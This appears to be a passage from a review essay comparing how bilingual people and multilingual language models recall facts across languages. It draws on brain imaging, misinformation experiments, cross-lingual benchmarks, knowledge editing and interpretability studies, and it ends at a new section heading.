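Brain imaging has also produced conflicting results. The review *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* attributes the conflict largely to differences in method. It describes a 1999 experiment by Illes and colleagues in which eight people fluent in both English and Spanish judged the meanings of words while in a scanner. Both languages activated the same areas, with no detectable difference. But an area can respond to both languages and still represent meaning differently in each.

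Chen (2024), in *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, looked for differences in how the brain responds to meaning in two languages. Six native Chinese speakers who were fluent in English read the same true stories in both languages, for more than two hours in each, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For each small block of brain tissue, Chen built a statistical model that predicted activity from the meanings of the words. Chen used the models to sort locations on the brain's surface into five groups, according to whether they responded most to family, communication, thinking, places, or numbers and names. Among locations where the models predicted activity well, 81% fell into the same group in both languages. Models built from one language could also predict activity in the other.

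The match was incomplete, and some differences were consistent across people. For example, brain locations that responded to places also responded more to numbers in English and more to actions in Chinese. Chen's laboratory published the study in 2026 as *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*.

Each block of tissue in these scans was about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres and contained a great many neurons, so two separate populations could sit side by side in the same block. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings from individual neurons that address this problem. Four balanced bilinguals with severe epilepsy already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, so that doctors could locate their seizures. Researchers recorded hundreds of neurons while the patients listened to matched stories and podcasts in English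 and Spanish, read phrases aloud and held conversations.

Only a few percent of the neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Most responded to different kinds of meaning in the two languages. But when two English words produced similar patterns of activity across all the neurons, their Spanish translations also produced patterns similar to each other.

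An invented example with two neurons shows how both results can be true. The numbers are firing rates:

| English word | Neuron A | Neuron B | Spanish word | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | gato | 4 | 4 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | perro | 3 | 4 |
| galaxy | 1 | 5 | galaxia | 0 | 1 |

Neuron B responds most to "galaxy" in English and least to "galaxia" in Spanish. But if the firing rates are plotted as coordinates, "cat" is 1 unit from "dog" and 5 from "galaxy", and "gato" is 1 unit from "perro" and 5 from "galaxia". The Spanish words form the same triangle as the English ones, rotated by a quarter turn and shifted. Yan suggests that such a rotation lets the two languages share a structure of meaning without interfering with each other.

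A matching structure isn't enough to prove that bilinguals have one store. Zada (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, reports that speakers of English, Chinese and French also share representations of meaning, though they are different people with separate memories. Two stores in one head could match for the same reason, since both would describe the same world. Yan's stronger evidence for one store is that nearly the same neurons contributed to both maps, and to nearly the same degree.

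These two studies tested how bilinguals understand words, not whether they can recall in one language what they learned in the other. *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task* (Hussey, Christianson and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing memory, using a version of Kintsch's task. Five patients had to recognise words they had seen before in either Spanish or English. Neurons in the right hippocampus fired more when a word returned in the same language, and neurons in the left hippocampus fired more when it returned in the other. So the brain apparently registers both that a meaning is familiar and whether the wording is familiar too. The sample was very small, and in a test of English one patient supplied the exact missing word for only one of 40 gaps in a text.

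### Are two stores necessary?

A single store is enough to produce language-dependent recall, as long as people encode the language as part of a memory. By the encoding specificity principle, they then recall the memory more easily when asked in the same language, because the question matches more of what they stored. With enough other cues, they can still recall it in their other language, which would be impossible if each language had its own sealed store.

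A language tag can explain language-dependent memory only if it helps people recall the memory. Bilinguals might be able to report the language of a memory without the language having helped them recall it, so the near-perfect scores in MacLeod's surprise test don't explain language-dependent memory by themselves. Researchers could test the connection by teaching bilinguals facts in two languages and waiting until they had forgotten which language some of the facts came in. If matching the test language to the learning language still helped with those facts, the benefit would have to come from something other than a tag that people can report, such as the exact wording or the associations of the language.

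It is easier to explain bilingual memory without two stores than to rule them out, because good enough translation between two stores could look like a single store. The two possibilities should be easiest to tell apart when information changes. Someone with two stores could read in English that a friend had moved and still give the old address in Spanish, unless they had translated the news. Someone with one store should usually give the new address in either language.

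Research on misleading information comes closest to such a test, and it favours one store. In the robbery experiment by Shaw, Garcia and Robles, false details affected bilinguals' answers just as much when the language changed as when it stayed the same. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021), in *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, had expected language to matter. They showed 56 Russian speakers with good English a silent video of a theft from a car, followed by two written accounts, one in each language, with five false details in each. Participants were as likely to accept false details from the English account as from the Russian one. They also made mistakes about which account, and therefore which language, a detail had come from.

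## Do multilingual models show the same pattern?

To compare models with bilinguals fairly, we need to know whether a model answers better in the language in which it learned a fact, whether this holds when only one answer is correct, and whether a model that fails gives a wrong answer or no answer. Almost every test of models uses single-answer questions. Marian and Kaushanskaya found that language had no reliable effect on bilinguals' accuracy with such questions, so a clear gap between languages in models' accuracy would mean that models differ from people, unless the models were asked about much more obscure facts.

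### Facts about 13 countries

Aggarwal and colleagues wrote roughly 800 questions about cities, artists, athletes, landmarks, festivals and politicians from 13 countries, such as which country Mumbai is in. They translated every question into 13 languages and paired each language with one country, such as Nepali with Nepal and Swahili with Kenya. For each country's questions, they compared the errors models made in that country's language with the errors they made in the other twelve.

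All 14 models made more errors in the other languages. These are the results for five of them, with the number of parameters in billions at the end of each name:

| Model | Errors in the country's language | Errors in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.0% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.7% | 66.0% |

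These models date from 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. The design is still useful because it includes every combination of country and language. Models are worse at Nepali than at English, but Nepali counts towards both columns, so weakness in particular languages can't easily explain the gap.

A more serious problem is that the correct answer in the first column is always the country paired with the language. A model that recalled nothing and answered "Nepal" to every question in Nepali would make no errors in that column. Some of the gap may therefore come from guessing. Researchers could find out how much by counting how often the wrong answers name the country paired with the question's language.

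*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing questions in their original language with English translations. For every language tested, GPT and Gemini models did better on the original questions than on the translations. English is usually a model's strongest language, so proficiency alone should have produced the opposite result. But a translated question may be harder to understand, and the researchers could only presume that the models had learned the facts in the original language.

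### How often a model has read a fact

Developers rarely publish the text they train their models on, so it is hard to know in which language a model learned a fact. The developers of OLMo-7B did publish its training text, and they saved copies of the model at many stages of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, used these copies to follow 1,197 facts in 12 languages. To estimate how often the model had read in Chinese that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they counted the training documents that contained the Chinese names of both places.

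The more often a fact appeared, the more likely the model was to recall it. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of frequency was .93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Individual facts were harder to predict. Liu and colleagues chose the best frequency cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. They were right about 84% of facts in Greek but only 60% in Spanish.

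Accuracy in English reached about 80% in the first eighth of training and then hardly improved. Accuracy in most other languages stayed well below that. When the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too. So for these widely known facts, the model had a smaller selection of the same facts in Greek, for example, rather than a separate collection.

The model recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question, including 209 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute these successes mainly to transfer from English, which they describe as limited. Transfer was most common on questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in. Lucky guesses are also most common on these questions, so some of the apparent transfer may be guessing.

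Liu and colleagues argue that bilinguals, unlike models, can usually recall in one proficient language what they learned in the other. The two papers they cite, Marian and Neisser's study of life events and a paper on how bilinguals learn to read, are weak support for the claim about people.

Other human evidence supports them better. Spelke and Tsivkin's participants recalled non-numerical facts equally well in either language, and Bilgin's participants could still recall stories after a change of language. But these experiments tested people who spoke both languages fairly well, whereas OLMo's training text was mostly English. A closer human counterpart to OLMo would be an English speaker who knows a little Greek and Arabic, who would also struggle with many of the questions.

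### Teaching a model invented facts

Researchers can control the language in which a model learns something by inventing facts and adding them to its training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. This method is the nearest counterpart to teaching bilinguals a story in one language and testing them in the other.

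The researchers trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic. They scattered short advertisements, news items and forum replies that mentioned the invented facts through the training text. They divided the facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of English and Arabic frequency (about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in each language). They then tested each fact with five new four-option questions in each language.

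To compare the value of the two languages, they fitted a straight line to the results. For English questions, the line for a small model with 360 million parameters was:

accuracy = .489 + .000490 × (times seen in English) + .000003 × (times seen in Arabic)

Seeing a fact 1,000 times in English raised accuracy on English questions by 49 percentage points, while seeing it 1,000 times in Arabic raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

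Averaged over both directions, encountering a fact in the other language helped 0.9% as much as encountering it in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% when the researchers paired English with Russian, and 5.9% in an English-Arabic model with 7 billion parameters. These estimates are rough, partly because accuracy levels off as a fact is repeated, so a straight line fits poorly. A curve that allowed for this fitted better and put the benefit from the other language even closer to zero.

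Bilinguals don't show such an extreme effect. Vander Beken and Brysbaert's students did as well in English as in Dutch when they only had to judge statements true or false. Gaber's multiple-choice questions also included the right answer among the options, but seeing it didn't help the model use what it had read in the other language.

Culture and grammar can't be the whole cause. A model reads text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Gaber and colleagues made a second "language" by giving every English token a new number and changing nothing else. The model again showed no detectable transfer between it and English. When they instead replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order, the value of an encounter in the other language rose from 0.9% to 12.6%.

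The two copies of English are roughly like Serbian written in the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Someone who reads both alphabets can presumably learn a fact in one and answer a question about it in the other. But that person has also heard Serbian spoken, which links the two spellings of each word, and the model had no such link.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap in ordinary models. Gaber and colleagues made sure that no document appeared in both languages, whereas ordinary training text includes translations, which could help a model connect the two languages. They also spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so a model had to work out that two unfamiliar strings named the same spice. But facts about people with common names transferred almost as poorly, so unfamiliar names don't fully explain the gap.

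Other training experiments have found more transfer, so near-total failure is not inevitable. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), researchers trained very small models on invented facts in artificial languages. The models recalled every fact in the language they had learned it in, and 40% to 100% of facts in another language, depending on the statistical properties of the training text.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) used real facts. The researchers further trained an English model on Persian and altered the training data so that the model could neither learn the tested facts from Persian text nor guess them from superficial clues. Only a small fraction of what the model had learned in English transferred to Persian. General facts transferred more often than facts related to Persian, which suggests that a topic's association with a language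 is not enough to make its facts accessible in that language.

### How large is the gap in recent models?

The best recent figures come from *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on facts from single-language Wikipedia articles, as Diskind and colleagues did. It asked every question ten times in the article's original language and ten times in each of several others.

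Google's Gemini 3 Flash was correct 68.5% of the time in the original language and 60.5% in the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.5% and 45.2%, respectively. These gaps of 8 and about 10 percentage points are similar to the upper end of what Romanou and colleagues found with regional exam questions.

Another way to measure the gap is to calculate what share of the questions a model answered correctly in the original language it also answered correctly in the others. That share was 78% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67% for Claude Opus 4.7. But this measure mixes the effect of language with variation between attempts. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random, in every language. It would score only 50%, even though language has no effect on its accuracy.

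Bajpai and colleagues therefore compared how often a model answered each question correctly in the original language and in the others. They estimate that when Gemini 3 Flash always answers a question correctly in the original language, it answers correctly about 85% of the time in another language. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure is about 74%. So ordinary variation explained some of the apparent inconsistency, but most of it remained after this correction.

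Progress on these facts may be slow, though Bajpai and colleagues describe it as stalled. When they divided the models by how recent their training text was, the median on this corrected measure rose from 65% in the older group to 75% in the newer one. The gap was much smaller in mathematics, where Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.4 points lower outside English and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no lower.

Spelke and Tsivkin found nearly the reverse in people, for whom only exact numbers depended on the language they had learned in. But their participants had to retrieve sums they had recently learned, while the models had to work out answers to word problems.

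Recent models resemble bilinguals in needing more processing after a change of language. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 19% more intermediate reasoning when a factual question was not in its original language. With reasoning set to the minimum, the performance gap between questions in their original language and those in another language widened from 8.0 to 13.4 points. The closest human result is the possible delay in answering Marian and Kaushanskaya's single-answer questions.

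A different script also made recall harder for models. On the corrected measure, the average across all 20 models was 79% when the two languages shared a script and 62% when they did not. The mathematics problems showed no such difference. This suggests that recognising names is a large part of the difficulty, since working out how many eggs a farmer sells doesn't require recognising the farmer's name.

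Newer models still do worse outside English on other tasks. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored .062 lower outside English on a reading comprehension test, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored .101 below its English score of .489. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) reports gaps of about 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on agent tasks, with three attempts at each. These results don't measure recall of facts, and poor understanding of the question's language could explain them.

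Besides weak proficiency, we also have to rule out the possibility that a second attempt by a different route helped the model. Diskind and colleagues found that prompting a model to work through other languages helped it recall even facts that its training text contained in the language of the question. Recalling a fact only after switching languages therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned the fact in the new language.

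### People and models side by side

The table shows the main human and model results. For the two-answer questions, it gives the average share of answers that people had learned in the language of the question and the average share they had learned in their other language.

| Study | Task | Languages match | Languages differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian and Kaushanskaya | Bilinguals, two-answer questions | 61.5% | 38.5% |
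| Marian and Kaushanskaya | Bilinguals, single-answer questions | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Marian and Fausey | Balanced bilinguals, newly taught facts | More correct | Fewer correct |
| Gaber and colleagues | Small model, invented facts seen 1,000 times | 98% | 49% |
| *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* | Very small models, invented facts | 100% | 40–100% |
| Bajpai and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, real facts | 68.5% | 60.5% |
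| Bajpai and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, real facts | 55.5% | 45.2% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. For two-answer questions, they show which true answer people gave, not how accurate they were. The 98% and 49% for Gaber's model come from the fitted line, which also gives 49% for a fact the model had never seen in any language. Seeing a fact in the other language therefore gave the model almost no help. The model also chose from four options, whereas the bilinguals had to produce an answer.

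The amount of practice differed even more, since Marian and Fausey's participants had just heard each fact, while Gaber's model had read it about 1,000 times. Each study of bilinguals also used one pair of languages, whereas Bajpai and colleagues averaged over many, including several with different scripts.

The direction of the effect can still be compared. Models clearly show a gap between languages on single-answer questions, while bilinguals show one for some newly taught material but not reliably for facts they already knew. Much of this difference may come from the choice of facts. Marian and Kaushanskaya asked bilinguals about fairly familiar facts, while models have been tested on topics with a Wikipedia article in only one language, which are obscure almost everywhere else. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo answered almost perfectly in Russian when a fact appeared in more than 1,000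 training documents. Models may therefore resemble people more closely on familiar facts, although OLMo could have learned those facts directly in Russian.

In a fairer test, researchers would ask bilinguals and models the same questions about local facts, some well known and some obscure. They would need to check which facts each person had learned, and in which language, because language can't affect recall of a fact the person never learned.

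### Wrong answers or no answers?

Models sometimes fail by giving a false answer. Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B which country Dijon is in. It correctly answered France in English, but in Hindi it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. This commission error doesn't show that the model had stored false information about Dijon, because it had misread the question. Diskind's example of the Preconsa district was an omission, because the model responded that it could find no information.

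The usual tests don't show which kind of error is more common. Gaber and colleagues' model had to choose one of four options, so every failure was a commission error. Bajpai and colleagues let models answer in their own words but told them to provide only the answer, which may have encouraged guessing. The AI graders marked wrong answers and unattempted questions separately, but the published accuracy scores combine them. Separate figures would show how often a change of language led to a false answer.

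Bilgin's participants added false details mainly when they switched from English to Turkish, so a comparison with models would have to count errors separately for each direction of switching. It would also have to give both people and models an explicit option to answer "I don't know."

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) comes closer to measuring contradictions, because it had eight models judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. If a model judges a claim true in English and false in another language, one of the verdicts must be wrong. The researchers measured how well each model separated true claims from false ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were higher in English than in the other languages by .046 on average, but by .116 and .130 in the two smallest models. Opposite verdicts still don't prove that a model holds contradictory beliefs, because one of them could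 be a guess.

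## Does the explanation of human recall carry over to a model?

A model and a person can produce the same pattern of answers for different reasons. The best-supported account of bilingual recall is that people keep what they learn in one store, along with some trace of the language they learned it in, so a question in another language is a poorer cue. Researchers can read and alter a model's internal activity far more freely than a person's, so they can look for a counterpart to each element of this account.

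### Shared grammar and shared facts

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They split the activity in each model's middle layer into thousands of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. For each language, they picked the 32 features that mattered most for detecting a property such as number, gender or tense. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

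Overlap could be incidental, so they also switched features off. When they removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the accuracy of simple classifiers that identified grammatical properties from Llama's activity fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter had nearly the same effect (64%). Strengthening a single feature could also change a translation, for example from the present tense to the past.

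Brinkmann and colleagues ask how apt the comparison with human bilinguals is, since the overlap between languages in the brain depends on proficiency and when people learned the second language. Their results make the comparison reasonable for grammar, but a shared feature for "plural" is very different from a shared record of a fact, such as where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law.

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B complete factual statements such as "The main religion in Thailand is" in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They then used the logit lens, which turns the activity in an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model had stopped there. When the model answered correctly in a language other than English, the English answer tended to emerge first. The answer in the language of the question overtook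 it only in the last few layers.

The model completed only 21.3% of the statements correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, it had formed the right answer in English but failed to translate it into the other language. In the remaining 78.3%, the right answer never ranked first in English either.

An intervention suggests that the model had stored some of the facts in the second group, though it may never have stored others. Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activity on prompts with five worked examples, then added that average while it answered questions without examples. They made a similar adjustment to encourage translation in the late layers. Together, the adjustments raised accuracy by 19 points on average. The researchers used the same adjustments for every question and language, so the adjustments can't have supplied the word "Buddhism". But they may have helped the model guess, since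 a question about a country's main religion has few plausible answers. The study also covered only one small model and ten kinds of fact.

In an earlier study, *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to classify GPT-3.5 as a compound, coordinate or subordinate bilingual from its answers alone. They expected a compound model to perform equally well in every language, a coordinate one to reason separately in each, and a subordinate one to translate everything into its strongest language and back. On 50 factual multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 scored 96% in English and French but 80% in Japanese and 68% in Chinese. When it wrote job applications in Chinese, more than half closed with a literal translation of "Sincerely" and fewer than 1% with the proper Chinese formula.

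Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was largely subordinate, with English as its native language. The letters support this better than the scores do, because a gap in accuracy doesn't rule out the compound type. A person with a single store and weak Chinese would also score lower in Chinese. Lu and colleagues later found English-centred steps inside a model, which gives the subordinate reading some support. Brinkmann and colleagues prefer to describe the common medium as concepts that lean towards English rather than as English words.

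### Is there a language tag?

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) report the nearest thing to a language tag. They took a model's internal activity at the end of one sentence and inserted it while the model was processing another. If the first sentence is "France's capital is" and the second is "La capital de Inglaterra es" ("The capital of England is"), doing this at certain layers makes the model answer "London" instead of "Londres". The inserted activity carries over the instruction to name a capital in English, but not France itself.

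Activity transplanted from somewhat earlier layers carried the kind of fact requested but not the language. For example, inserting activity from "France's capital is" into a Spanish sentence about France's official language could make the model name the capital in Spanish. So in two of the three models, the kind of fact arrives first, and the language arrives just before the model extracts the answer. In the third, mT5, both seemed to arrive at about the same time.

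An instruction formed in English works on a country named in Spanish, so the models must represent countries and kinds of fact in much the same way in both languages. This is good evidence for sharing between languages, but Fierro and colleagues used only facts that the models recalled correctly. The models may work differently when recall fails.

The mark of language that Fierro and colleagues found specifies the language in which to answer. It differs from the human language tags that MacLeod tested, which record the language in which a person saw a word. Fierro and colleagues did not look for a record of that kind.

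The language in which a model learns something may affect later recall even if the model stores no separate label for that language. Training adjusts the parameters while the network is processing particular words in a particular language. If an Arabic sentence produces different activity from its English translation, training on each will change different associations.

### When the cue does not match

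Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, apply the encoding specificity principle to attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier words as it processes the current one. The model computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the keys of the words so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that word's value it takes in. In symbols:

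attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1. Dinh and colleagues suggest that the query works as a retrieval cue, the key as an index and the value as the stored content.

Dinh and colleagues tested this by pairing prompts of the same length that had different answers, then swapping the attention keys, values, or both between them. With the wrong keys, models gave the right answer only about 30–40% of the time, but they did not switch to the other prompt's answer. This failed match looked like an omission, and Dinh and colleagues compare it to forgetting something that is still stored. With the wrong values, models gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, which looked like a commission error because the match succeeded but returned the wrong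 content. When both were swapped, models always gave the other prompt's answer.

The experiment is weaker evidence about memory than its vocabulary suggests, because the keys and values come from the words of the prompt, and exchanging both is nearly the same as giving the model the other prompt. A second experiment tested something closer to long-term memory, using passages from novels that the models could reproduce word for word. Blanking the keys of distinctive words, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, generally damaged recall more than blanking the keys of random words. If such words are the cues, translating a question would remove many of them, but Dinh and colleagues did not vary the language.

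Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, did vary it. Their experiment resembles the test of whether someone who reads in English that a friend has moved will give the new address in Spanish. They edited Llama-3.1-8B's parameters to give it a new answer to an English question, then put the same question in other languages. One of their three editing methods gave these results on one set of facts:

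| Language of the question | Cases in which the new answer became more probable than the old one |
|---|---|
| English (the language of the edit) | 97% |
| German | 90% |
| Hindi | 59% |
| Chinese | 58% |
| Urdu | 54% |

When bilinguals read misleading accounts of a robbery or a theft, the new information affected their answers equally in both languages, so it transferred better than the model edits did. But those people read and understood a text, whereas an edit directly changes a few chosen layers. Verma and colleagues note that a method doesn't necessarily write an edit where the model stores the fact. The poor transfer of edits between languages is therefore weak evidence against a shared store.

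It is more informative about cues. The editing methods treat part of each layer as a table that turns a cue, in the form of a list of numbers, into an answer. An edit made with the English cue adds a certain change to the answer. A question in another language receives only a fraction of that change:

fraction received = match between the English cue and the other cue ÷ match of the English cue with itself

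In a simplified example, the English cue is (1, 0), the German one (0.4, 0.9) and the Hindi one (0.05, 1). The match between two cues is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers, so German receives 0.4 of the change and Hindi 0.05. Verma and colleagues' calculation also accounts for how common each pattern of activity is in ordinary text. They found that the fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

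This is close to the encoding specificity principle written as a formula. But the change needed to produce the new answer in Hindi was also largely different from the change needed in English, and Verma and colleagues found that this was a larger obstacle than the mismatch between cues. When they retrained a model to bring the cues closer together, more of the change took effect across languages, but the edits still transferred only partly.

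Calderon and colleagues provide evidence both for and against the principle. Their main finding is that recall, more than storage, now limits leading models. They also gave models two versions of each question, one close to the wording of the Wikipedia article and one in more natural language. Under the principle, the closer wording should have been the better cue, but they found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

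The order of the question did matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article, but 74% when the question reversed it. The disadvantage disappeared when models only had to choose the right answer from a list, much as people recognise names they can't recall. So a cue can fail for a model because it reverses the order in which the fact was written, but an ordinary rewording may do no harm. Translation changes far more than a rewording does, particularly the spelling of names, so neither result predicts how large the effect of translation should be.

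### Supplying the start of the answer

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 freely downloadable models. They asked a factual question, began the model's response with the first token of the right answer, and let the model continue. Their main results exclude one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

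Cueing each model with the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors on questions in English. A random first token made every model less accurate. The correct first token raised every model's accuracy in all seven languages tested. For the largest Llama model, the gain was 20.3 percentage points in English, 15.2 in Arabic and 8.9 in Russian. Sok and colleagues think the cue helped less in Russian because the first token was often a single Cyrillic letter, which reveals little of the word.

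They call the parallel with human memory a "motivating analogy" and do not claim that people and models share a mechanism. The cue also poses a problem because it gives information about the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris without knowing the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone also had to allow for lucky guesses when they gave students category names as cues.

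To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as two cities. They started the model's answer to each question with the first token of either the right answer or its partner's answer, using only pairs for which the model had initially rated the two tokens about equally likely. Llama-3.1-8B changed its original answer slightly more often after the wrong token (78%) than after the right one (74%), so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model knew the right one. But the four models tested continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models apparently had some information about the answer beyond what the token revealed, though the preference is far from decisive.

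Other evidence supports this. When Llama-3.1-8B had no cue but could reason step by step and had 16 attempts, it corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Some of those successes will have been lucky, but luck should have helped with the other errors too.

None of this shows that a change of language causes the failures. Sok and colleagues did not know in which language a model had learned each fact, and their cue was part of the answer, whereas a language is part of the setting. They do show that the right answer often loses to a competing one. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third of those in which that token ranked below the top thousand. When they searched for a better start to the answer without using the right answer, the models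 usually remained more confident in their own wrong answer.

### The ratio rule in a model

Competition between candidates is also what the ratio rule describes in people, and a model's choice of words has the same mathematical form. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

probability of A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) + …)

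Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If we call e^(score) the strength of a candidate, this is exactly the ratio rule. Adding to a score multiplies the strength. For example, a language bonus of log 3, or about 1.10, triples an answer's strength, because e^(score + log 3) = 3 × e^(score), and so triples its odds against any other candidate.

Take the question of where Stiglitz studied law, which a model got wrong when it worked through English and right when it worked through Spanish. Suppose that there are two candidates, and that Spanish adds log 3 to the score of the right one because the model learned the fact in Spanish. The numbers are invented:

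| Working language | Score of La Plata (right) | Score of Buenos Aires (wrong) | Strengths | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0.69 | 1 and 2 | .33 and .67 |
| Spanish | 1.10 | 0.69 | 3 and 2 | .60 and .40 |

The odds of the right answer triple, from 1:2 in English to 3:2 in Spanish. If the model always chooses the more probable answer, a moderate bonus can therefore take it from wrong every time in English to right every time in Spanish.

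A question with one correct answer can have more than one candidate, as with Springfield and Chicago. Here the wrong candidate is the default that Diskind and colleagues described, and the model gives it when the correct answer is weak. For a well-known fact, the correct answer would be so much stronger than the default that the bonus would hardly matter, which may partly explain why contradictions are more common with obscure facts.

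Researchers could estimate the size of a real bonus by asking the same question many times in each language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method, sampling ten answers at each of two temperatures, 0.8 and 1.2, and treating the frequency of an answer as a measure of its probability. The model divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so lower temperatures favour the leading candidate. A bonus of log 3 would multiply the odds by 3.9 at a temperature of 0.8 and by 2.5 at 1.2. Researchers would therefore have to report the temperature with any estimate, and ten samples would give only a rough one.

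Any set of positive strengths can be rewritten as softmax scores, so the match between the two formulas is not evidence that people and models recall facts in the same way. Softmax also compares tokens rather than whole answers, which may have several spellings. And a bonus describes an effect of language without explaining it. Some of Lu and colleagues' errors happened after the right answer had already won in English, when the model then lost it. A question with a garbled name, like the one about the Preconsa district, fails before the right answer can compete.

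### Where the mechanisms differ

A person can remember a fact together with the occasion on which they learned it. Someone who heard about Lugouqiao in a history lesson may recall the teacher, the classroom and the Mandarin used in the lesson, and any of these can help them recall the fact. A model has no such occasions to recall. Each training document slightly adjusts the same parameters, and the adjustments accumulate without a record of when or where each one came from. This difference matters less for general knowledge, because most people can't say when they learned, for example, that Hawaii is an island.

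People with a word on the tip of their tongue may also think back to where they learned it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model's intermediate reasoning works similarly. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. Since the facts didn't require several steps of inference, the reasoning probably helped by producing more cues. Unlike the cues a person gets from a remembered scene, these come from text the model has just written. Calderon and colleagues do not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes.

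The strength of a memory also has different sources in people and models. A child may remember a telephone number because a parent insisted on it, or a party because something went wrong there. In models, the best predictor is how often a fact appears in the training text. Calderon and colleagues used visits to a fact's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of its popularity. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the most popular facts and 94.5% of the least popular. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the most popular and 63.3% of the least popular. A language with little training text will therefore tend to provide weak memories as well as poor cues, whereas a person may have had their most memorable experiences in a language they rarely use.

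Even who speaks which language may make little difference to a model. On Ervin and Osgood's theory, a child who hears one language from each parent should keep the two more separate than a child who hears both from everyone. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on invented family conversations in English and a second language. In one version each speaker used only one language, and in another each could use both. Models trained on the two versions did about equally well on tests of grammar and word meaning. These tests don't measure recall of facts, and Zeng and colleagues present their models as a baseline that lacks many of the mechanisms of human development.

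Finally, a person who searches their memory and finds nothing can stop, but a model always produces a next token, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 however weak every candidate is. The model answers "I don't know" only if that response scores higher than the alternatives. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, which asked only for the answer, fewer than 5% of responses were partly right, unattempted or impossible to check.

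A model without further training may not even produce a plausible guess. *PolyFact* reports that, in every language, one such model failed mainly by producing incoherent output, including random numbers, the word "what" and mixtures of languages. Developers can train models to decline more often, and people sometimes bluff, so this difference between people and models is not absolute. But where the person from Moldova struggles to recall the digits in English, a model with the same failure of recall could give a complete but false telephone number.

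## When does a person who answers differently in two languages still know one thing?

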